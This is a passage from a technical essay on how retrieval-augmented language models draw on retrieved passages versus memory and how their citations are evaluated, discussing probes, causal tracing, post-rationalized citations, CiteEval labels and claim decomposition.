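Brink and colleagues' probe, which identifies the source of an answer from the model's hidden states, seems to do much better. They gave models SQuAD questions that the models could answer unaided, along with the paragraph containing the answer. The probe classified 87.1% of the answers as contextual. Brink and colleagues conclude that models overwhelmingly rely on the context when either source would suffice. They also argue that the probe can't simply be detecting whether a fact is in the model's memory, because it would then have classified these answers as parametric.

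When the paragraph was irrelevant, the probe assigned 92% of the answers to memory, but that counts as a success only if the models answered from memory. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites research in which six models were given some context, relevant or not, and in over 60% of cases disregarded the answer they had learned. If this happened here, some of the answers the probe assigned to memory may have been wrong guesses rather than recalled facts.

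The strongest reason to doubt the 87.1% is the probe's drop to 0.724 on paragraphs that contained the answer's words in an unrelated context. If memory was the true source in these cases, the probe wrongly chose the passage 28% of the time, compared with 8% for irrelevant paragraphs. The answer's words are always present when both sources are sufficient, so they could explain some of the contextual readings there too. However, Brink and colleagues did not verify that the paragraphs were irrelevant. Some may have helped the model, in which case the supposed errors could be correct.

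The 87.1% is how often the probe gives a particular reading, and it does not measure accuracy. Unlike the training prompts, these prompts gave the model two usable sources, so there is no correct label to compare the reading with. Brink and colleagues call for human evaluation, but people who read the prompt and the answer would face the same ambiguity.

Interventions inside other models offer some indirect support. In *From RAGs to rich parameters*, Wadhwa, Seetharaman and colleagues (2024) used causal tracing on Llama-2 7B and Phi-2, a smaller model from Microsoft. This technique garbles part of the prompt so that the model becomes less likely to give the answer, then restores one internal state from an undisturbed run and measures how much of the answer's probability returns. They focused on the layers where a model retrieves facts about the subject of a question. In Llama-2, restoring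 these states had an average effect of 0.2 without a passage and 0.0375 with one, about a fifth as much.

They also blocked the model's attention between particular words to stop information passing directly from one to the other. With a passage in the prompt, blocking the link from the subject of the question to the end of the prompt, where the answer begins, lowered the answer's probability by less than 5%. Blocking the link to the same place from the answer's words in the passage lowered it by about 20% in Llama-2 and 25% in Phi-2.

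This fits the view that models mostly take the answer from the passage when they can. But the causal tracing used only 50 prompts, and the two conditions are not fully comparable because Wadhwa and colleagues garbled the whole passage in one and only the subject in the other. GPT-4 wrote the passages and placed the answer near the start of each, which may have made it unusually easy to find. Blocking the passage also left most of the answer's probability in place. That remaining probability could have come from memory, or from other words in the prompt that had already picked up the information.

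### Citations added after the answer

A model's own citations may not show which passages it used. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call a citation correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful if the document also influenced the statement. A model may answer from memory and then look for a document that agrees, which they call post-rationalization.

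In their example, a model asked for the capital of Germany answers "Berlin" and cites a document that names Berlin as the capital. The output is the same whether the model took the answer from that document or produced it from memory and then found a match, so a reader can't tell which happened. A reader could, however, notice if the model cited a second document that only praises Berlin's nightlife, since that citation would be wrong.

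Wallat and colleagues looked for signs of this matching in Command R+, Cohere's 104-billion-parameter model trained for RAG. Its standard procedure is to write an answer without citations and then a version with them. They took short cited phrases, usually two to four tokens long, from the model's answers, added each phrase to a different document and ran the model again. The phrase reappeared in 63% to 70% of the new answers. In those cases, the model cited the altered document for 12% of phrases if the document was random, 57% if it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% if the model had cited it for something else.

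Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with four-word phrases. In one case the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. When they added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the summary instead, although the article about Ledger was still in the prompt.

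They also asked how often the model would have cited the altered document without the planted words. It would never have cited a relevant but uncited document, because removing the words restores the original prompt and therefore the original answer. The planted words therefore account for the whole effect, which was 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% on three sets of questions about Wikipedia and 2.9% on a set based on web pages. Results for documents already cited for something else need more careful interpretation. If any citation of the document counts, the model cited these documents in 100% of cases before planting and 79% to 90% after.

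These rates are far below the 57% for Command R+, partly because Khan and Bhuyan included answers in which the phrase did not reappear. They found that the phrase returned in at least 60% of answers even without planting, so leaving out answers that lacked it would raise 14.8% only to about 25%. The rest of the gap probably comes from differences between the models and the way they add citations. Rewarding correct answers during training doesn't seem to help, since three search agents trained this way from the same Qwen model followed the planted words about as often as the original, and one did slightly worse.

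A moved citation shows that the model chose it partly by matching words, not that the answer came from memory. In the Ledger example, the model could have taken the answer from the article about him and then attached the wrong number. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) reports related evidence from inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, whose decisions to cite depend heavily on shallow cues, such as whether the passage mentions the same entity as the answer. When a passage repeats something the model has memorized, these cues point to the right passage whether or not the model used it, so the citation can't show whether the answer came from the passage or from memory.

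### An experiment that could decide

A useful experiment has to begin with facts that the model can really get from both places. Farahani and Johansson (2024), in *Deciphering the Interplay of Parametric and Non-parametric Memory in Retrieval-augmented Language Models*, selected such facts for ATLAS, an earlier RAG model. They kept only questions that ATLAS answered correctly both with and without a passage. They then replaced the answer in the passage with a false one and measured

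$$Y = \log \frac{P(\text{false answer} \mid \text{passage})}{P(\text{true answer} \mid \text{passage})}$$

before and after the change. A large increase in $Y$ means that the model copies from the passage, and they found that ATLAS relied more on the passage than on its memory.

ATLAS's answer depended on crude features of the passage. Asked for the capital of Sweden, it answered "Milan" with a probability of 0.95 when the passage said that Milan became Sweden's official capital in 1634. The probability rose to 0.98 when the passage said only that Milan "became well-known in Sweden". When the passage instead called Milan the capital of Italy, ATLAS answered "Stockholm".

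But Brink and colleagues' objection to conflict prompts applies here too, because the result shows only which source the model follows when the passage and its memory disagree. When both give "Stockholm", the model may use either one or both.

Researchers can avoid the conflict by giving the two sources different forms of the same fact. For example, they could invent a bridge, fine-tune a model on text that gives its length as 2 kilometres, and supply a passage that gives it as 2,000 metres. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned without the bridge, would show what the model writes from the passage alone. If the first copy answers in kilometres much more often than the second, its memory must be contributing. An answer in metres is less conclusive, because the model could recall the length and then adopt the passage's units.

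Deciding those cases requires interventions while the model writes the answer, with the prompt left unchanged. Wadhwa and colleagues' blocking technique is a starting point. Researchers would block the route from the passage to the answer, then the route for recalling the fact, then both. The possible explanations predict different results:

| How the model produced the answer | Passage route blocked | Recall route blocked | Both blocked |
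|---|---|---|---|
| From the passage only | Answer lost | Answer kept | Answer lost |
| From memory only | Answer kept | Answer lost | Answer lost |
| From both, either one sufficient | Answer kept | Answer kept | Answer lost |
| From both, each one necessary | Answer lost | Answer lost | Answer lost |

The blocks would first have to work on prompts with a single source, such as those in AttriWiki, where the correct result is known. They would also have to act late in the model's computation, because an early block might cause the model to switch to the other source, and deleting a passage is ambiguous for the same reason.

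Running the AttriWiki probe on the same answers would then test the 87.1% figure directly. If the probe detects use of the passage, blocking the passage route should remove most of the answers it labels contextual, and blocking recall should remove few of them. If it mainly detects that the answer's words appear in the prompt, its labels should be poor predictors of which block removes an answer.

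## Sentences that mix retrieved and remembered claims

S3 reads "A hub repeats everything it hears, whereas a switch directs traffic." Passage 1 supports the claim about hubs, but the claim about switches can only have come from the model's memory. A judge can label each half easily enough, but CiteEval requires one label for the whole sentence.

### CiteEval's rule and the citation numbered 0

CiteEval labels S3 as Retrieval, as it does any sentence that combines the passages with another source, however little comes from the passages. A sentence with one retrieved date and five remembered facts would get the same label. This fits the labels' purpose, because half of S3 does need a citation.

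The rule doesn't cover sentences that mix sources without drawing on a retrieved passage. Suppose the model had written "S5's three hubs cost more than a typical router", taking the total from its own earlier sentence and the price of a router from memory. The Response and Model labels each require a sentence to come solely from one source, so neither fits. A judge would have to trace the total back to Passage 2 and choose Retrieval, or else choose Response or Model against its definition.

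Xu and colleagues let annotators cite the remembered part of a Retrieval sentence as 0, which stands for the model's own knowledge. When annotators edit the citations, they can add a 0 to mark a fact that they can't find in the query, the passages or the response, or reasonably infer from them. The ideal citations for S3 would then be Passage 1 and 0. The 0 only marks missing evidence. The models under test aren't told about it, and the software that extracts their citations keeps only the numbers 1 to 10.

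Xu and colleagues argue that a mixed sentence can never get the top rating of 5, even with the best available citation, because the reader can't verify all of it. Under the guidelines, a 5 requires full support, a 4 means the sentence is "mostly supported", and a 3 means it has noticeable gaps. S3 would probably get a 3.

This penalises the model for what it wrote, since it could not have cited anything better. But CiteEval leaves S6, the sentence about Ethernet, out of the score. A model could therefore raise its score by splitting S3 in two, without changing the content or the citation. "A hub repeats everything it hears", with a citation to Passage 1, could earn a 5, and "A switch directs traffic" would become a Model sentence with no rating. Under TREC's recall formula, S3 earns half a point as one sentence, and the two shorter sentences also average half a point.

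### To cite or not to cite

S3 as written misleads readers with or without a citation. If the model cites Passage 1 at the end of the sentence, the claim about switches also looks supported, and readers who don't check may believe the whole sentence. Without the citation, the whole sentence looks unsupported, and readers can't find the passage that would confirm the claim about hubs.

Part of the problem is that Xu and colleagues told their models to put citations at the end of each sentence. A citation straight after "hears" would show that Passage 1 covers only the first half. The second half would still be ambiguous, because a reader couldn't tell a remembered claim from one whose citation the model left out.

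Xu and colleagues suggest that future systems could use a special marker for parametric knowledge. This would identify remembered claims if models could tell which of their claims came from memory. Abbas and colleagues' experiments with planted false facts cast doubt on that ability, because the larger models cited passages for nearly all their remembered claims.

### What the 3.1% leaves out

In Xu and colleagues' data, 3.1% of the sentences have the Model label, but the label applies only to sentences that come wholly from memory. In the invented answer, two of the six sentences contain a remembered claim, but only S6 has the Model label.

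A larger count shows how far the two measures can diverge. Hirsch, Slobodkin and colleagues (2025), in *LAQuer*, split generated summaries and answers into single facts and found an average of 2.6 per sentence. Suppose that 1,000 sentences have 2.6 claims each and the same label shares as Xu and colleagues' data:

| | Sentences | Remembered claims |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 31 | 81 |
| Retrieval, with one remembered claim each | 87 | 87 |
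| Retrieval, with none | 783 | 0 |
| Query and Response | 99 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 168 of 2,600 |

If we assume that one in ten Retrieval sentences mixes retrieved and remembered claims, then 6.5% of claims are remembered, but Model sentences still make up 3.1% of all sentences.

The Model label also includes linking phrases without any facts, which inflates the 3.1%. But there are 28 times as many Retrieval sentences as Model sentences, so even a low rate of mixing among them could outweigh this.

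Nobody has published the rate of mixed sentences in these answers. Xu and colleagues' ratings give a loose upper limit of 38%, the share of ratings below 5. That group should include all the mixed sentences, along with sentences that had poor citations. Counting the citations numbered 0 would give a much better estimate, but the published statistics combine them with other missing evidence, which accounts for 11.3% of the annotators' citation decisions.

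### Claims and spans as units

Labels could instead apply to units smaller than a sentence, such as claims or spans. A claim is a single statement, often reworded so that it makes sense alone, while a span is a stretch of the answer's own words. With either unit, the hub half of S3 could be labeled Retrieval and the switch half Model. Xu and colleagues note that their framework could extend to smaller pieces of text.

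Hirsch and colleagues propose letting the reader choose the span. In their main example, someone asks whether genetically modified food should carry a label. The answer includes a sentence saying that consumers deserve to know what they are eating and that labelling could reduce confusion and distrust. One document supports the first part and another supports the second. A reader who doubts only the first part highlights "They deserve to know what they are eating", and the system looks for the source spans that support those words. This takes two steps:

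1. A language model rewrites the highlighted words as a complete statement, replacing "They" with "Consumers".
2. The system finds the words in the source documents that support the statement, either by prompting a language model or by comparing hidden states.

This saves reading. In a set of summaries where people had marked the supporting text, the spans behind a single fact averaged 128 characters, compared with 231 for a whole sentence. That is a reduction of 45%. (Hirsch and colleagues report 54%, but the larger number in their comparison, 278.5, is the length of the full source sentences behind a single fact.)

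But the selected text often does not support the claim. Hirsch and colleagues manually checked 20 examples per condition. For answers to questions, the full documents supported 90.9% of the rewritten facts, while the spans chosen by the prompted model supported 59.5%. For summaries, the figures were 91.5% and 39.0%. The model often left out text that identified the broader subject. In a summary of Brett Kavanaugh's confirmation hearings, for example, it selected the issues under discussion but not the words showing that they concerned the Supreme Court.

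The system also assumes that support exists for whatever a reader highlights, which is a weakness for S3. If a reader highlights "a switch directs traffic", the right response is that no passage supports it. But when the prompted model fails to return usable text, the system falls back on the answer's original citations or on all the documents. In the tests on answers without citations, it returned some text for every fact. A reader would have to notice that the returned text isn't about directing traffic.

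### What a claim loses outside its sentence

Xu and colleagues' original version of S3 calls a switch "a more intelligent device". When they split the sentence, this phrase ends up in the second claim, which doesn't mention the hub, so a judge who sees only that claim can't tell what the switch is more intelligent than.

The loss can also make a false claim look true. *Molecular Facts* (Gunjal and Durrett, 2024) gives the example of an answer that says Ann Jansson, a Swedish footballer, won a medal at the 1986 European Athletics Championships. If the claim is shortened so that it identifies her only as "Ann Jansson", it can match evidence about someone else with that name.

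Adding context back causes the opposite problem. In an example from Gunjal and Durrett, "The album was released in 2018" becomes "The 'Blackpink in Your Area' compilation album was released in 2018". The new version mixes the release date with a second claim, that the album is a compilation. If the evidence confirms the date but doesn't mention a compilation, a judge will reject the whole sentence, although the part being tested was correct.

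To measure this, Gunjal and Durrett started with 812 claims from ChatGPT answers and generated evidence that supported the original claim but not the added detail. A simple rewriting prompt changed 13.4% of all the claims from supported to unsupported, and a more restrictive one changed 3.9%. After checking these cases by hand, they estimated that about 6% of claims on average had a real problem. If the errors were independent, an answer with 15 claims would have about a 60% chance of containing at least one.

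Splitting also makes percentages harder to compare, because people disagree about what counts as one claim. Gunjal and Durrett cite a comparison where one method found an average of 20.2 claims per biography and another found 32.9. Sentences are cruder units, but researchers usually agree on how many there are.

### Errors from splitting

In *VetScore* (2026), which evaluates long answers to veterinary questions, a manual check of 120 text segments found problems in 11 of the splits, five of which slightly changed the meaning. Correcting the faulty splits barely affected the final scores. In *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning* (2026), the best method reached an F1 of only 81.8 out of 100 on 635 sentences that people had already split into facts. This test is stricter, since a fact counts as correct only if it keeps exactly the same citations as its sentence. That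 requirement is questionable for a mixed sentence, because the half of S3 about the switch should not inherit the citation to Passage 1.

Splitting addresses an error described in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026), in which judges accept a claim with several parts because the evidence supports some of them. A judge might wrongly accept S3 for this reason. But the effect of splitting on overall accuracy has been inconsistent. In *MiniCheck* (2024), it made almost no difference to GPT-4's accuracy and multiplied the cost by two to four. In *Think Right, Not More* (2025), it lowered performance on numerical claims, mainly because some sub-questions drew the model towards side issues.

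Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, offer an explanation. They split 399 rumours from Twitter into 1,169 smaller claims. Annotators marked the evidence for each one and labelled it true, false or unverified. A 14-billion-parameter model then judged the rumours that had a clear true or false answer:

| What the model received | Macro-F1 |
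|---|---|
| The whole rumour and all its evidence | 0.564 |
| Smaller claims with correct labels, all the evidence repeated for each | 0.587 |
| Smaller claims with correct labels, each with its own evidence | 0.627 |
| Smaller claims without labels, each with its own evidence | 0.549 |

The best result depended on giving the model the correct label for every part, and a judge in practical use would not have these labels. On another dataset, splitting the claims without labels or separate evidence lowered the score from 0.755 to 0.688. Splitting S3 is therefore only useful if the judge can match one half with the right passage and detect that the other half has none.

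### How much source text to cite

In *Are Finer Citations Always Better?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how the size of the cited text affects citation quality. They asked four models, with 8 to 120 billion parameters, 585 questions about long documents. They divided each document into numbered chunks of $k$ sentences, with $k$ ranging from 1 to 32, and asked the model to cite chunks by number. The document's content stayed the same for every value of $k$. A judge scored the citations, and Wang and colleagues compared only statements that cited similar total amounts of text.

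Chunks of four or eight sentences worked best in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and amount of cited text, and single-sentence chunks were never best. When the 70-billion-parameter Llama model cited 8 to 15 sentences for a statement, its citation F1 was 0.372 with single-sentence chunks and 0.667 with eight-sentence chunks. For each model overall, switching to the best size changed answer correctness by between −2.3% and +4.4%.

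Some of this gain may come from the scoring. A chunk counts as relevant if any part of it is relevant, so larger chunks are more likely to count. Wang and colleagues reply that recall does not have this bias, because the judge reads all the cited text together, and that recall usually falls at the largest sizes. That fall shows that chunks can be too large, but it leaves open how much of the improvement from small to medium chunks comes from the scoring.

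The statements being compared may also differ in difficulty. With chunks of eight sentences ($k = 8$), one citation puts a statement in the group with 8 to 15 cited sentences. With single sentences ($k = 1$), a statement needs at least eight citations to get there, so the group probably contains harder claims at $k = 1$. The group had 339 statements at $k = 1$ and 1,077 at $k = 8$.

Even if the whole effect is real, it isn't evidence against splitting S3, because Wang and colleagues varied the unit of the source and not the statements in the answer. Their results suggest that a system should let a model cite a paragraph for the claim about hubs, but they don't bear on whether the claim about switches should have its own label.

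### Judges that split the answer

In *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, Zhang (2026) varied how a judge assessed an answer by comparing several prompts with similar levels of detail. The judge received a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and decided whether the reference supported the candidate fully, partially or not at all. One prompt told the judge to split the candidate into claims and check each against the reference. A "holistic" prompt told it to assess the candidate as a whole, and another told it to split the reference and check whether the candidate covered each part.

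Each of three datasets supplied 200 questions with two candidates each. One candidate was always an exact copy of the reference. For TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions, the other was a false answer. For ASQA and QAMPARI, whose questions have several correct answers, the other contained only half of those answers, and Zhang counted it as partially supported. These are the ranges of accuracy for three judges, Opus-4.6, GPT-4.1 and Gemini Flash Lite:

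| Dataset | Split the candidate | Holistic | Split the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 96.3–97.8% | 93.0–97.0% | 95.5–98.5% |
| ASQA | 55.0–77.8% | 69.8–85.0% | 86.8–97.5% |
| QAMPARI | 92.8–97.5% | 99.3–99.8% | 99.5–99.8% |

On ASQA, splitting the candidate into claims worked worse than the holistic prompt for every judge, and it used more tokens. It worked worse because an answer can leave out half of what is correct and still contain only true claims, so a judge that checks only those claims will find nothing wrong. The missing half appears only in a list of the reference's claims.

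S3 has the opposite fault. It leaves nothing out of Passage 1 but adds a claim the passage doesn't contain, and a list of the answer's claims would include that addition. The TruthfulQA results are the closest match, since the judge has to catch a bad claim. Splitting the candidate was slightly more accurate than the holistic prompt for all three judges, but among them the difference was statistically significant only for Gemini Flash Lite. It was also significant for Sonnet-4.6, which Zhang tested on only two of the prompts. Zhang also relabelled 60 of the candidates by hand and accepted nine incomplete ASQA answers as supported, because what they said was correct. Under those labels, splitting the candidate beat the holistic prompt for each of the three judges, but only by one or two answers.

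This evidence favours splitting the answer to find unsupported claims, but counts against splitting it to check whether the answer is complete. Finding the remembered half of S3 means finding an unsupported claim. But the bad answers in TruthfulQA are false throughout and contradict the reference, whereas the claim about switches is true and the passages don't mention it. A closer test would take sentences that a passage fully supports, add a true claim found in none of the passages, and ask both kinds of judge to mark the unsupported words. Repeating the test with the added claim in its own sentence would show how many of the errors come from mixing.

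## Sentences that depend on earlier or later sentences

An annotator can split S3 into a claim about hubs and a claim about switches because each makes sense alone. Many other sentences depend on earlier text for their meaning or their evidence. "It lasts three years" means little until the reader knows what "it" is, and "Three hubs therefore cost $60" is unsupported without the price of one hub. CiteEval's Response label covers only sentences that depend on earlier text for evidence.

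An answer can also give a conclusion before its evidence, as S2 does. The label definitions work badly in this case, because moving S2 to the end of the answer changes its label even if its wording stays the same.

### Working out what a sentence claims

When a sentence depends on earlier ones for its meaning, AIS paraphrases it into a full statement called an explicature. Rashkin and colleagues define the context $c$ of a sentence $x$ as the time and all the user's and system's sentences before $x$. The explicature $E(c, x)$ must make sense given only the time, without those earlier sentences, and must be true in exactly the circumstances in which $x$ was true in its original place. AIS then applies the "according to" test to the explicature.

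The earlier sentences therefore determine what the claim is, but the source alone has to support it. In one example, the system gives George Harrison's age and then says of his album, "It was the first solo album by a member of the Beatles." The explicature replaces "It" with *Wonderwall Music*. The title comes from earlier in the conversation, but the evidence that this was the first solo album by a Beatle has to come from the source.

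A sentence without pronouns can need the same treatment. "George Harrison was 25 years old" is incomplete because it doesn't say when. Other sentences have no explicature. If the system answers the question about Harrison's age with "the band was The Beatles", nothing earlier identifies "the band", so the sentence fails without being checked against the source.

This definition excludes whatever comes after the sentence. Rashkin and colleagues mention in a footnote that the context could also include the rest of the answer, which would cover words that refer forwards. If an answer begins "This one is cheaper" and names the switch only in the next sentence, the opening is clear only under the footnote's definition.

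Tools that extract claims for fact-checking also differ in how much surrounding text they use. The method in *VERISCORE* (2024) gives a language model up to three preceding sentences and at most one following sentence. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) presents Claimify, which uses five earlier sentences and no later ones to resolve ambiguous words. Claimify discards sentences that remain ambiguous, so it would probably discard "This one is cheaper".

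CiteEval's judge receives the whole answer in one prompt, which it needs in order to tell what a word like "it" refers to. For example, Passage 2 gives the lifetimes of both devices. If the model writes about the switch and then adds, wrongly, "It lasts one year," a judge that received only this sentence and Passage 2 might accept it, because the passage gives one year as the lifetime of a hub. The judge also needs the sentences in order, since it can't apply the Response label without knowing what came earlier.

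### Borrowed meaning and borrowed evidence

Suppose the model has just written "A switch costs $30", and compare two ways it might continue:

- "It lasts three years."
- "Two of them cost $60."

Without the earlier sentence, a reader couldn't tell that either continuation is about switches. Written out in full, they are "A switch lasts three years" and "Two switches cost $60". The earlier sentence doesn't give a lifetime, so the evidence for three years has to come from Passage 2. That continuation is Retrieval and needs a citation. The other is Response and doesn't need one, because the price of two switches follows from the price of one.

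An annotator can therefore separate the two kinds of dependence by writing out the explicature and checking whether the earlier sentences entail it. CiteEval's guidelines don't describe this procedure, but they seem to call for it by requiring that a Response sentence derive solely from preceding sentences.

The word "solely" is a problem here too, because Passage 2 also gives the price of a switch and so entails the price of two. Read literally, the rule that mixed sentences are Retrieval would exclude almost all reasoning about retrieved facts from the Response label, probably including Xu and colleagues' own example about the calories in an Oreo, whose figures presumably came from a passage. The Response label only works if "relying on" the passages means that the reader has to go back to them for a missing premise. S4 states every premise of S5, so on this reading S5 is Response.

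Restatements are still hard to attribute. If the model adds "In short, a switch lasts three years" after S4, the new sentence follows from S4 and also nearly copies Passage 2. An annotator who chooses Retrieval then has to decide whether the sentence needs its own citation. The human guidelines give some reason not to require one, because they let annotators delete a citation as redundant if the citations of "a larger cited context" already contain the evidence. The judge's prompt omits the phrase about the larger context, so an automatic judge may be stricter.

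A Response label also doesn't show where the facts behind a sentence came from. Suppose the model recalls that Ethernet dates from 1973 and the World Wide Web from 1989, and then writes that Ethernet is 16 years older. That sentence is labeled Response, and the subtraction is easy to check, but both dates came from memory. To judge whether the conclusion is true, a reader has to look at the labels of the sentences it depends on.

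### A gap in the definitions

The conclusion can also come first, as in "Ethernet is older than the World Wide Web. Ethernet dates from 1973. The Web dates from 1989." Here, the query and the passages mention neither Ethernet nor the Web. Under a literal reading of CiteEval's definitions, none of the four labels fits the opening sentence. It isn't Query, because it adds a claim to the question, and it isn't Retrieval, because no passage supports it. It isn't Response, because that label explicitly excludes reliance on later sentences. It isn't Model either, because that label excludes anything a reader can reasonably infer from the response, and a reader can infer the opening sentence from the two dates.

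The problem disappears if "the response" in the definition of Model means only the earlier part of the answer. That reading fits Xu and colleagues' introduction of the response context, which points out that models build on their preceding statements. But the definition of Model, unlike that of Response, doesn't distinguish preceding from succeeding sentences, so an annotator could reasonably take "the response" to mean the whole answer.

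The judge's third rule for ambiguous cases closes the gap by limiting a sentence supported only by later text to Query, Retrieval or Model. It doesn't specify how to choose among them, so the judge has to return to the definitions. The claim about Ethernet then gets the Model label, because it restates nothing and no passage supports it. In effect, the rule requires the judge to disregard later sentences when applying the Model label too.

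### Moving a sentence changes its label

S2, "Over three years the switch is cheaper", is different because a reader can work it out from the prices and lifetimes in Passage 2. S4 and S5 give the same calculation, but they come after S2, and the only sentence before S2 restates the question. S2 is therefore Retrieval, and without a citation it lowers the score.

Buchmann and Gurevych also expect citations for answers that a model has to work out. Some questions in their benchmark ask for the time between two events reported in the news. The model must cite the articles containing the dates, even though the interval appears in none of them.

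If S2 comes after S5 instead, the reader already has the lifetimes from S4 and the total from S5. S2 now follows from earlier sentences, so it becomes Response and needs no citation.

The effect on the score can be large. Suppose the model cites Passage 1 for S3 and Passage 2 for S4, and nothing else. An annotator might give S3 a 3 because its citation covers only half of it, S4 a 5, and any Retrieval sentence without a citation a 1. The answer then averages 3.0 over three rated sentences with S2 in its original place, but 4.0 over two with S2 after S5, even though the wording and citations are the same.

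A developer could exploit this by training a model to put its conclusions last. But citing Passage 2 for S2 would work better, since a rating of 5 for S2 would bring the average to 4.3 without any reordering. Models can often supply this kind of citation. In Buchmann and Gurevych's tests, one set of questions had yes-or-no answers, which never appear word for word in the source. Every model with more than 3 billion parameters cited the right passage for at least 97% of the questions it answered correctly. (Those questions didn't require a sum, so S2 may be somewhat harder.)

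The claim that Ethernet is older than the Web is labeled Model if it comes before the two dates and Response if it comes after them. CiteEval leaves both kinds of sentence out of the score, so the order doesn't change the score here. Order affects the score only when a passage supports the claim.

### Announcing what comes next

Some opening sentences claim very little. Suppose the model writes "There are two reasons to choose a switch" and then gives the cost over three years and the longer lifetime. The sentence doesn't repeat the question, and the number of reasons isn't in any passage. CiteEval's definition of Model includes transitional expressions without substantial claims, so Model is the natural label and the sentence needs no citation. It would still be wrong if three reasons followed, and a reader could notice that by counting, but CiteEval doesn't rate the sentence.

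Other schemes use the later text to recognise such a sentence as an introduction. Metropolitansky and Larson told their annotators to read a whole paragraph before judging any sentence in it. According to their guidelines, a high-level introduction to the sentences that follow usually contains no verifiable claim. One example is "Climate change has had several significant economic effects, such as:", followed by a list of the effects. Claimify receives five later sentences when it decides whether a sentence contains anything to verify, but none when it resolves ambiguous words. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* also includes instructions to skip introductions and previews, along with pure conclusions and summaries.

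Using later text in this way is easier to defend than treating it as a source. The list of effects shows the purpose of the sentence about climate change, but the items in the list still need their own evidence. S2 shouldn't get the same exemption, because it makes a specific claim that a reader could check regardless of what follows.

### Should later text count as a source?

The best reason for CiteEval's rule is that a model writes from left to right. S4 and S5 did not exist when the model wrote S2, so they can't have been the source of S2. Causal methods would probably show the same difference between an early and a late S2. ContextCite keeps the earlier part of the answer when it deletes passages, so it could trace an early S2 to Passage 2 but might trace a late S2 to no passage.

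The rule also prevents circular support. Consider an answer that consists of "The switch is the cheaper of the two. The hub is the dearer of the two." Each sentence entails the other. If later text counted, both could be Response and neither would need a citation. When only earlier text counts, the opening sentence needs some other label, and every chain of Response sentences has to lead back to a sentence that isn't Response. (The judge's rule for replies that report no answer is an exception.)

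But a model may not write its answer in the order it worked it out. It could have compared $60 with $30 in the preliminary reasoning that Xu and colleagues deleted before annotation, and then opened its answer with S2. S2 would then follow from earlier text that the annotators never had. In that case, the argument from writing order would support Response, whereas the visible answer and the passages support Retrieval.

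A reader who doubts S2 can read on to S4 and follow its citation to Passage 2. Apart from this rule, CiteEval judges support, and S4 and S5 give S2 the same support wherever it appears. The rule also disadvantages answers that begin with the conclusion, where readers often want it.

The rule causes little trouble for S2, because the model can cite one passage. It is harder to justify for an opening sentence that sums up a long answer. Suppose five later sentences each report a different passage. The opening sentence counts as Retrieval, but Xu and colleagues' prompt allowed at most three citations per sentence, so the model couldn't cite all five passages. The same summary at the end of the answer would count as Response and need no citations.

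Models are also worse at citing several documents for one statement. When Llama-3.3-70B answered correctly, it cited 98.8% of the required passages for Buchmann and Gurevych's yes-or-no questions, but only 61.4% for the news questions, which required about two articles on average. A scheme could reasonably let an opening summary rely on the cited sentences below it, as long as those sentences don't rely on the summary.

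No study appears to have measured how well annotators agree on sentences supported only by later text. Xu and colleagues' alpha of 0.980 covers all sentences together, and their models' answers averaged only about two sentences, so such cases were probably rare. Metropolitansky and Larson's annotators reached an alpha of 0.72 when deciding whether sentences contained a factual claim, but there is no separate figure for introductions. Researchers could measure agreement on sentences supported by later text by collecting answers that open with a conclusion, moving the conclusion to the end, and asking separate groups of annotators to label each version.

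### Replies that no answer was found

The exception is a one-sentence reply reporting that no answer could be found. CiteEval's judge must label it Response, although no sentence comes before it.

Retrieval would be a worse choice because it would require a citation, and no citation to a single passage could show that the answer is missing from all ten. Query doesn't fit either, because the reply adds something to the question. That leaves Response and Model. CiteEval leaves both out of the score, so the choice between them doesn't affect it, but it does affect the published shares of each label. Refusals count towards the Response share and not the Model share, which is sensible if readers will take the Model share as a sign of how much the models remembered.

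The deleted reasoning offers another justification. Before replying "No answer is found", a model may well have noted that none of the passages covered the question. The visible sentence would then follow from an earlier one, as the definition requires, but the annotators and the judge never received that earlier sentence.

The label doesn't depend on whether the refusal is correct. If someone asks what a hub costs and the model replies that it found no answer, Passage 2 shows that the reply is wrong. CiteEval still labels it Response and has no sentence left to rate. Similarly, under Metropolitansky and Larson's guidelines, a remark that the search results gave no indication of something contains no verifiable claim. That is convenient for a fact-checker searching for outside evidence, but anyone who has the passages can check the remark by reading them.

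The rule doesn't cover longer refusals, such as "The passages give prices and lifetimes. They do not give power consumption." The second sentence doesn't follow from the first, and no passage mentions power consumption. Xu and colleagues treat abstention in general as Response, so a judge would probably give the second sentence that label, but the instructions don't require it.

### When a neighbouring citation is enough

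Under CiteEval, each Retrieval sentence should have its own citation, but writers of long reports often cite a source once for several sentences. In *DEER*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2025) allow for this when they evaluate deep-research systems, which search the web in many steps and then write a long report with citations. In the reports they examined, 37.5% of the claims that needed outside evidence had no citation of their own but relied on one elsewhere in the report.

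They sort claims into six classes, A to F, mainly by where the supporting citation is. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) adapt these classes to decide which citations belong to a sentence. The examples below assume that the invented answer is a single paragraph in which S4 cites Passage 2 and no other sentence has a citation. The examples for D and E are additional invented sentences.

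| Class | Where the support is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A | A citation in the sentence itself | S4, prices and lifetimes |
| B | A citation in the same section or paragraph | S2 and S5, the cost comparison |
| C | A citation in an earlier section or paragraph | S5, if it began a new paragraph |
| D | None needed: introduction or recap | "There are two reasons to choose a switch." |
| E | None needed: common knowledge or opinion | "Offices use computers." |
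| F | Needed, but none found | S6, the origin of Ethernet |

S2 is in class B whether it comes before S4 or after S5, because Hirsch and colleagues' definition of B requires only that the citation be in the same section or paragraph. Their definition of F mentions the sentences immediately before and after the claim.

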